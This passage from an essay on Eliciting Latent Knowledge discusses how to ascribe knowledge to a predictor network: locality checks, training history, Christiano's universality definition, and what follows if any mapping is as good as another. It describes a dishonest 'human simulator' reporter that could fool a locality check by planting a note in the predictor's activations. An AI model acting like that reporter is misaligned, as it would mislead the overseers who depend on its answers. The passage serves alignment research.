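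Another limit is locality, which means the reporter should rely on the parts of the predictor that deal with the question. Demski considers asking the reporter to modify the predictor so that it reasons as if, for example, the robber had stayed at home, and then checking whether its other answers change sensibly. A human simulator could pass this check by writing a note such as "the robber stayed at home" in the predictor's activations, then answering from the note and its own model of people. But it would read from the same place for every question, whereas an honest reporter would read from different places for the diamond, the robber and the camera. This difference is useful evidence, though Demski leaves open how to turn it into a rule. A predictor might also spread everything it knows over the whole layer.

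A representation's history may settle what it refers to when its present structure does not. The name "Neptune" refers to the planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. The model-theory post suggests following each of the predictor's concepts from its first appearance in training, for instance by looking for a new cat detector just after the training data starts to include cats. *Nuances with ascription universality* warns that full access to a system's internals may not be enough if the process that produced the system stays opaque.

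A network's training history can't always settle what it believes, because training data that never included fakes fits both "diamond" and "looks like a diamond". It would also be strange if history alone settled the matter, because two networks with identical weights but different histories could then have different beliefs, even though they would make the same forecasts for every plan. It seems better to treat history as evidence about how a network will handle new cases.

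### Ascribing beliefs in every reasonable way

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano avoids having to choose between accounts of what a model knows. He instead asks when a question-answering system A is better informed than any particular simpler computation C. This matters for amplification, in which people answer hard questions with the help of many AI assistants, and for debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Both may fail if an AI can reason in ways that no team of people could follow.

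To compare A with C, we have to say what C believes. Christiano considers all reasonable ways of ascribing beliefs to C, not just one. For example, we could ascribe two sets of beliefs to a system that answers the same questions differently in Spanish and English. We could also ascribe beliefs to a part of C, such as a routine that arranges data in memory as if it expected certain data to be needed soon. These ascriptions only define the goal, and nobody has to carry them out. A must be so well informed that someone who has its answer has no reason to move towards C's answer, whichever ascription they use.

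Suppose the Spanish answers put the probability that the diamond is there at 0.9 and the English answers put it at 0.2. A single reporter would have to choose one or average them, while a universal system would have to work out why they differ and give an answer we would trust more than either.

This deals fairly well with scrambled mappings. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign answers to a rock, and one of them gets every question right. But an assignment chosen without knowing the answers is only a set of guesses, so it gives us no reason to move away from A's. If the assignment was chosen with that knowledge, its information comes from whoever chose it, not from the rock. The word "reasonable" has to exclude such an assignment by limiting what the mapping may contain. Christiano calls the definition preliminary and expects the right one to depend closely on what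 it is used for.

### If the arguments hold

Suppose first that the trivialists are right and every mapping is as good as any other. There would then be no fact about what the predictor knows, and no difference between a reporter that lies and one that passes on the predictor's mistake. There would still be a fact about whether the vault contains the diamond, so the owner could still want a reporter whose answers are true, but could no longer get one by asking for honesty. This outcome would be the most damaging for ELK, but it has the weakest support, because it requires that causal structure, simplicity and success on new cases give no reason to prefer one mapping over another.

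If we choose between mappings by their simplicity, knowledge becomes a matter of degree. The first toy predictor knows to a high degree whether the diamond is there, since a reporter only has to read one unit. A network that stores the same fact in encrypted form knows it to a very low degree. Elicitation would still have a goal, but "does the model know this?" would have no exact answer in borderline cases.

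Geiger and colleagues let the purpose of an explanation determine which mappings are suitable, which suggests that what a model knows is relative to a purpose. Demski similarly asks which notion of knowledge matters for reducing the risk from AI, and is unsure of the answer. Ascriptions of knowledge can depend on a purpose without being arbitrary. If an owner wants to know whether new plans will keep the diamond safe, that purpose excludes any mapping that works only for old plans. But an owner who wants to predict the predictor's mistakes may need a different mapping from an owner who wants the best available estimate of where the diamond is.

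A more cautious conclusion is that a model definitely knows something only if every acceptable mapping implies that it does. This fits well with ARC's reliance on human judgment in clear cases, where acceptable mappings should agree. When they disagree, the owner can still act safely by rejecting a plan if any of them implies that the diamond is gone. But the owner will also reject some good plans, and will reject more of them the more mappings they can't rule out.

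That number may be largest for the most capable systems. A predictor that uses the concepts of diamonds and robbers leaves little room for rival dictionaries, but a predictor with very different concepts may have no state that clearly corresponds to either word. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch may make it difficult even to define ELK.
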